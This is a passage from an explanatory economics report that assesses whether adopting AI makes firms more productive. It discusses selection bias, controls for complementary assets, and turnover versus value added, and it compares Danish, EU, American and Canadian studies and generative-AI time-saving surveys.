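Suppose AI users sell 18% more per person than similar firms, but the gap vanishes between firms with equal assets, such as cloud storage and specialists. This could happen in two ways. Some firms may have become more productive by moving to the cloud and hiring specialists years ago, then later tried AI, which had no effect. Alternatively, firms may have taken up AI first, then added cloud storage and specialists because they needed them to make it work, and the combination raised their sales per person by 18%.

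The OECD's regressions could give identical results whether assets such as technical workers lead firms to use AI or result from its use. If the assets make firms both more likely to use AI and more productive, they are a confounder, and controlling for them correctly removes a bias. But if AI raises productivity by leading firms to build up these assets, controlling for them removes the effect the researcher is looking for. The surveys record AI use and the assets at the same time, so researchers cannot use them to tell the two cases apart. Both probably happen. Danish firms, for instance, raised their share of technical workers before they adopted AI and again afterwards.

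Overlap between technologies adds to the problem. Korea's measure of technology intensity includes big data analysis, which can overlap with AI, so controlling for it may also remove some of the difference in AI use between firms.

Other flaws push the estimate up. Technology intensity only counts technologies, so a firm that uses planning software throughout its business scores the same as one that rarely uses it, and controlling for this measure removes only part of the bias. Most of the surveys also don't measure the quality of management, which could raise both AI use and productivity. The British survey does, and firms in which more than 80% of managers held a recognised management qualification were 50% more productive than firms in which none did. (British AI users had no clear premium with or without the management variables.) The coefficient with assets held equal could therefore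 be above or below AI's true effect.

The OECD economists lean towards explaining AI users' higher productivity by other differences between firms. In a VoxEU column on their 2023 study, Calvino and Fontanelli wrote that the productivity premiums shrink or disappear with the controls and do not seem to reflect AI alone. They think that, in most countries, more digital and competitive firms were probably more likely to adopt AI. Calvino and Criscuolo add in *Generative AI And Productivity* that AI users tended to be more productive before they adopted it. Calvino and colleagues conclude that the firms benefiting from AI tend to be "already highly digitalised".

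None of these estimates establishes that AI makes firms more productive, because more productive firms may be more likely to adopt AI. The data also do not fully capture the boom in generative AI.

According to the executive summary, the premiums of AI users "depend on complementary investments", but the published regressions do not test this claim. If it is true, the premium should be larger for firms with ICT specialists than for firms without them. The extended regression estimates a single AI coefficient for both kinds of firm. To show a difference, it would need further terms that multiply AI use by each complementary asset.

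### What turnover per person misses

Turnover includes everything a firm buys from others and sells on. Suppose two furniture makers each sell €20 million a year. One has 100 employees and spends €12 million on materials and services. The other pays outside companies for assembly and delivery, so it has 60 employees but spends €15.2 million. Turnover per person is €200,000 at the first firm and €333,000 at the second, but value added per person is €80,000 at both.

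The industry effects do not correct for differences in outsourcing between firms in the same industry, such as two furniture makers. If AI users outsource more than their competitors, they will look more productive than they are. Turnover per person also rises when a firm charges higher prices or replaces workers with machines, and it does not account for how many hours people work.

As a check, Calvino and colleagues repeated the regressions for Belgium, the Netherlands and Portugal using value added per person. They don't publish the figures, but report that the coefficients for technology use tend to be smaller but remain significant in the Netherlands and Portugal. In Belgium, the premiums for big data analysis, robotics and the internet of things lost significance. They don't list AI among these, which suggests that its premium remained significant.

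The check appears to cover only the baseline regression, so it does not show whether Belgium's unusually large premium would remain if the analysis both used value added instead of turnover and compared firms with equal assets.

### Do other technologies do better?

Productivity premiums for big data analysis and robotics persist in the extended regression more often than those for AI. The table shows how many countries had a significant premium in the 2026 study. The last two columns are for the extended regression and include only countries that had a premium in the baseline.

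| Technology | Baseline | With assets equal, 10% level | With assets equal, 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10 of 14 | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Big data analysis | 10 of 11 | 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Robotics | 9 of 11 | 6 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| Internet of things | 9 of 11 | 4 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| 3D printing | 2 of 11 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |

Calvino and colleagues suggest that the productivity gains from big data analysis may depend less on a firm's other assets than the gains from AI do. Korea allows the cleanest comparison because the same 38,608 records cover every technology. Among Korean firms with equal assets, the productivity premium for big data analysis falls from 32% to 23%, while the premium for AI falls from 19% to 2% and the 14% premium for robots disappears.

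The difference between the results for AI and big data analysis is smaller than it looks. About a quarter of firms used big data analysis, compared with 4% to 10% for AI, and a larger group of users generally gives a more precise estimate, which is more likely to be statistically significant. Eurostat's definition of big data analysis also includes machine learning, so some of its premium may belong to firms that were using AI. Robots replace labour directly, and turnover per person rises whenever a firm produces the same amount with fewer people, even if the machines cost more than they save.

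The results for 3D printing are a good reason to interpret all the extended regressions cautiously. With assets equal, firms in Korea and Switzerland that used 3D printing were 12% less productive than similar firms, and those in Canada were 20% less productive. Firms that use 3D printers probably differ from their competitors in ways that the surveys do not record, since a printer is unlikely to reduce a Canadian firm's sales per person by a fifth. Firms that use AI may also differ from their competitors in unrecorded ways.

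## Does using AI make a firm more productive?

AI seems to have changed early users' productivity by a few per cent, sometimes for the worse. Studies with better data than a one-off survey have found gains of 3% to 4% in Denmark and the European Union (EU), short-run losses in American factories and no clear change in Canada. The Danish, American and Canadian studies measured AI use in 2021 or earlier, before ChatGPT was released.

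### Why one survey is not enough

When a survey shows that AI users are more productive than other firms, the gap has two parts:

productivity gap = effect of AI on its users + gap that would exist without AI

Economists use the term "selection" for the part of the productivity gap that existed before firms adopted AI. Suppose the firms that adopted it were already 15% more productive than the rest. If AI then raised their productivity by 3%, a survey would show a gap of about 18%. The gap would still be about 12% if AI lowered their productivity by 3%, and could be mistaken for a benefit of AI.

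Selection bias arises partly because productive firms are more likely to have the staff and data to make AI work. Causation can also run in reverse, as when a firm spends some of the profit from a good year on AI. The OECD's controls reduce selection bias, but only to the extent that the surveys record the differences between firms that affect both AI use and productivity.

Most surveys also don't record when a firm started using AI. Suppose AI lowers a firm's productivity by 5% for two years and raises it by 10% after that. If 60% of the users in a survey started within the past two years, the average effect is 0.6 × (−5) + 0.4 × 10, or +1%, although the effect on each firm is either −5% or +10%. New users can easily be the majority. In Denmark, the share of firms using AI rose from 7% in 2017 to 36% in 2021, according to Calvino and colleagues, so at least four in five of the 2021 users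 had started within four years.

To get around these problems, researchers need records of firms before and after they adopted AI, or something that pushed some firms to adopt AI for reasons unrelated to their productivity.

### Danish firms over time

Company accounts exist for every year, so researchers can follow a firm's productivity even if it answered the AI survey only once. In the Danish study that Calvino and colleagues summarise, Warzynski linked the 2017–2021 surveys to firms' accounts and worker records.

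Warzynski first compared early adopters with other firms over the following two years. Value added per worker grew 3.7% more at the adopters, and their share of technical workers rose by 7.1%. Comparing growth removes any permanent gap between the firms, because a firm that is always 15% ahead does not grow faster for that reason. But the adopters may already have been growing faster before they took up AI, since they had been hiring technical staff, and this comparison doesn't correct for that.

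The second method estimates a production function, an equation that relates a firm's output to what it uses to produce it:

log(value added) = a + b₁ log(capital) + b₂ log(technical staff) + b₃ log(other staff) + b₄ × AI + efficiency + e

Managers know how efficient their firm is and hire accordingly, but researchers cannot observe efficiency directly. Warzynski therefore used a method that infers it from the firm's other choices, typically its investment or its purchases of materials. The coefficient b₄, which measures the extra value added associated with AI when capital and both kinds of staff are equal, was around 3%.

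Warzynski then let the other coefficients differ between AI users and non-users. Both kinds of staff contributed more to output at firms with AI, while capital contributed less. For example, if b₂ were 0.20 without AI and 0.25 with it, 1% more technical staff would go with 0.20% more value added at a non-user and 0.25% more at an AI user. The OECD's own regressions don't let the coefficients differ in this way, so Warzynski's results are better evidence that how much a firm gains from AI depends on its staff, though they cover only one country.

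The main weakness of both methods is that firms chose whether to adopt AI. If a new chief executive brought in AI and fixed the supply chain in the same year, neither method would separate their effects. In *AI Adoption in Denmark and Productivity*, Warzynski (2022) asked what AI correlates with, and the results can still fairly be described as correlations.

### Predicting European adoption from American firms

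Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026), in *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, looked for a factor outside the firm that pushes it towards using AI. They linked company accounts to data from the European Investment Bank, the EU's lending institution, which surveys about 12,000 EU firms and 800 American ones each year.

One study matched each EU firm with American firms of the same sector and size that were similar in innovation, investment, management and external finance. It then replaced the EU firm's own decision about using AI with the share of those American firms that used it. This share is an instrumental variable, meaning something that affects whether a firm uses AI but should have no other connection with its productivity.

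The simplest version of the calculation divides the difference in productivity between two groups of firms by the difference in their AI use. Suppose EU firms whose American peers use AI a lot are 10 percentage points more likely to use it than other EU firms, and are 0.4% more productive. If AI is the only reason they are more productive, its effect on a firm that adopts it is 0.4% / 0.10, or 4%. Aldasoro and colleagues found a 4% effect on labour productivity using a fuller version that controls for country, sector, year and finances. Medium and large firms gained the most.

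The method fails if the American adoption rate is connected with European productivity in some way other than through European firms' use of AI. A global shock could create such a connection, though a local one such as a Spanish tax change would not, because American firms do not respond to it. For example, if demand for a certain kind of engineering rises everywhere, American firms in that field may buy AI while their European counterparts become more productive without it. The comparison also uses few American firms, about one for every fifteen EU firms.

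Another problem is that the survey question covers big data analytics as well as AI. By this measure, 24% of small EU firms were users, more than twice the 11% that Eurostat reported for AI in 2024. In the OECD's regressions, big data users kept their productivity premium more often than AI users did, so some of the 4% may come from big data.

Aldasoro and colleagues attribute the gain to capital deepening, meaning that each worker has more equipment and software. They found no effect on employment, and wages were higher at the adopting firms. If capital accounts for a third of output, as economists often assume, a firm needs about 12% more capital per worker to raise output per worker by 4% through capital alone. Labour productivity does not subtract the cost of that capital, so the firm's profits may rise by much less.

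### Losses before gains in American factories

For *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) worked with the US Census Bureau to survey manufacturers about AI. Answering was mandatory, and 68% of the sampled plants responded in 2021. The questions covered specific technologies, such as machine vision, and six uses, such as quality control and sales forecasting. In *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026) report that 22.8% of the roughly 28,500 plants used any AI.

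McElheran and colleagues combined the answers into an index of how much AI each plant used. They measured total factor productivity (TFP), which is output relative to labour, capital and other inputs together. A plant one standard deviation higher on the index had 1.33% lower TFP than a similar plant. The controls included cloud computing and data analytics, as well as management practices, which most of the OECD's surveys don't record.

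McElheran and colleagues' instrumental-variable estimate is far larger, a loss of about 44%. They do not treat it as typical, since it applies only to plants that adopted AI because they were not short of AI skills. It excludes highly digital plants that would have adopted AI anyway. The estimate also assumes that a shortage of AI skills is related to productivity only through AI adoption. This assumption could fail if the plants that run short of AI skills are ambitious, well-run ones that tried hard to use AI. Plants without a shortage would then look less productive for reasons unrelated to AI.

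The early adopters later grew faster. Among younger plants, one standard deviation more AI use was associated with about 2% higher growth in labour productivity between 2017 and 2021. Among firms of all ages, the same difference in AI use was associated with employment growth of 0.8% over four years in which the whole sector shrank by 1.5%.

Economists call a fall in productivity followed by a larger rise a J-curve, after its shape on a graph. One explanation for the fall is that measured output leaves out the work of preparing for a new technology. If 5 of a plant's 100 workers spend a year preparing data for an AI system, measured output falls by about 5% while the workforce stays the same. Measured productivity therefore falls, although the plant has built something that will be useful later.

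The other explanation is that AI really does disrupt production. A plant may run its old production line as a backup until the new system is reliable, or lose output while the system tests different settings. Consistent with this, McElheran and colleagues found that plants that used more AI held more half-finished goods, invested more in robots and cut staff. Older plants lost the most productivity, and about half of their loss was associated with abandoning structured management practices, such as regular reviews of performance targets, that had made them productive.

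The evidence is weaker for the rise than for the fall. The researchers don't know the year in which each business adopted AI, and their performance data end in 2022, so they can't say how long the losses last. The growth figures also leave out businesses that closed, which makes the recovery look better than it was for adopters as a whole.

Comparing plants may exaggerate the losses to the firm. McElheran and colleagues estimate that plants without AI had 40% higher labour productivity if they belonged to a firm that used AI elsewhere. This is another instrumental-variable estimate and is probably too high for a typical plant, but any gain at these plants would offset some of the losses at the plants that use AI.

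### Why the estimates differ

*Waiting for Takeoff* (2025), a report from the Canadian think tank The Dais, compares changes over time at firms that adopted AI between early 2020 and late 2021 with changes at other firms. It found no significant relationship between AI adoption and either the level or the growth of total factor productivity (TFP) one to two years later.

| Place | AI use measured as | Outcome | Estimate |
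|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | Yes or no | Value added per worker | 3.7% more growth over two years |
| Denmark | Yes or no | Value added with equal capital and staff | About 3% higher |
| EU | AI or big data analytics, yes or no | Labour productivity | 4% higher |
| United States | Index for each factory | TFP | 1.33% lower per standard deviation |
| Canada | Adopted in 2020 or 2021 | TFP | No clear change after one to two years |

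The choice of outcome could explain the difference between the EU and Canada. A firm that gives each worker more equipment raises its labour productivity, but its TFP stays the same if the equipment adds only the normal amount to output.

Controlling for capital cannot explain the difference between Denmark and the United States as easily, because the second Danish estimate also holds capital equal. The period doesn't explain it either, since the Danish surveys cover 2017–2021 and the American ones 2017 and 2021. Two differences in design seem more important. The American study covers only factories, where a new system can hold up a production line, while in Denmark AI use is most common in information and communication services. The American study also controls for more of the things that tend to come with AI. The OECD premia fell in every country when such controls were added, so the Danish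 estimate might fall too.

Calvino and colleagues interpret the Danish results as further evidence for the J-curve. The results support part of the idea, that firms need other investments alongside AI. But the adopters were already ahead after two years, and the summary mentions no initial loss.

### What a yes/no answer averages over

These estimates all group AI users together, although firms use AI in different ways. If a fifth of users build their own systems and gain 10% in productivity, while the rest buy ready-made ones and gain nothing, the average effect is 2%. A country where a larger share of users built their own systems would show a larger average effect, even if each type of use had the same effect in every country.

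In a separate study of French firms, Calvino and Fontanelli distinguished firms that buy AI from firms that develop their own. Buyers were more productive than other firms mainly because productive and digital firms were more likely to buy AI. Among developers, the link between AI and productivity remained after the analysis accounted for this kind of selection. This suggests that developers gain more from AI, although firms able to build it may have other strengths that the data don't measure.

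Castellacci (2026), in *From the firm- to the application-level*, argues that even this division is too coarse, because one firm may have many AI applications, some bought and some built. In his example, the accounting and consulting firm KPMG combined an AI assistant sold by the software company SAP with its own archive of past software migrations. Coding errors fell by half, and consultants reported saving about 90 minutes a day. A survey would record KPMG as a buyer, even though competitors who bought the same assistant would not have the archive.

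The effect of AI on productivity probably also depends on what a firm uses it for. A firm that uses AI to process invoices may see savings within months, while one that uses it to search for new materials may wait years for a product. Only four of the 44 recent studies that Castellacci reviewed record what firms use AI for. He recommends collecting data on each application instead of each firm. He does not estimate how productivity effects differ between applications, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement between studies such data would resolve.

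### Does generative AI change the picture?

Generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request, is cheaper to start using than the predictive systems behind most of the older evidence, and it seems to suit different firms. *Who Adopts AI?* (Pulito, Pytlikova and colleagues, 2026) used Danish surveys from 2023 and 2024 that asked about each technology separately. Firms with more science and engineering graduates were more likely to use machine learning and similar systems, while firms with more graduates in other subjects were more likely to use generative AI. The early losses in American factories may therefore not be a good guide to what happens when an office starts using a chatbot.

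In the four-country survey of executives by Yotzov and colleagues, over 90% of firms reported no material impact from AI on employment or productivity so far, according to Pulito and colleagues. But executives may not notice a small change, and they might not consider a gain of 3% or 4% material.

Workers do report that generative AI saves them time. In *Mind the Gap*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed workers in the United States and six European countries in 2025 and early 2026. They asked users of generative AI how many more hours they would have needed the previous week without it. In the United States, the reported savings averaged 6.1% of users' working time. Since 37.1% of workers had used it that week, the saving across all workers was 2.3% (0.371 × 6.1%). The average for the six European countries was 1.4%.

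These answers are compatible with what the executives say. A 2% time saving is hard to see in a firm's results, and it raises output only if workers use the time to do more work. The figure also relies on workers' guesses about how much longer their week's work would have taken without AI.

Using national statistics for industries in 29 European countries, Bick and colleagues then found that a 10-percentage-point higher share of firms using AI was associated with 2.4 to 5.0 percentage points of extra productivity growth between 2019 and 2024. They found no clear relationship for 2015 to 2019, before the recent advances in AI. This placebo test makes it less likely that the industries now using AI had always grown faster.

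The result for 2019–2024 is no longer statistically significant when Bick and colleagues leave out utilities, whose productivity is volatile, but the result for 2022–2024 remains significant in every version. The adoption rates come from 2025, after the growth they are supposed to explain, so here too the growth could have led to adoption rather than the reverse. Bick and colleagues say they do not establish causality.

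The size of the relationship is another reason for doubt. In the United States, industries with a 10-point higher share of workers using AI had 3.7 points of extra growth relative to trend between 2019 and 2025. If the additional users produced all of it, each would have to be about 37% more productive, yet American users report saving only 6% of their time. Much of the extra growth probably has other causes, such as the pandemic shift to remote work and online services, which favoured many of the industries that now use AI the most. Firms could also be gaining in ways that their workers don't notice, for example from AI that runs in the background.
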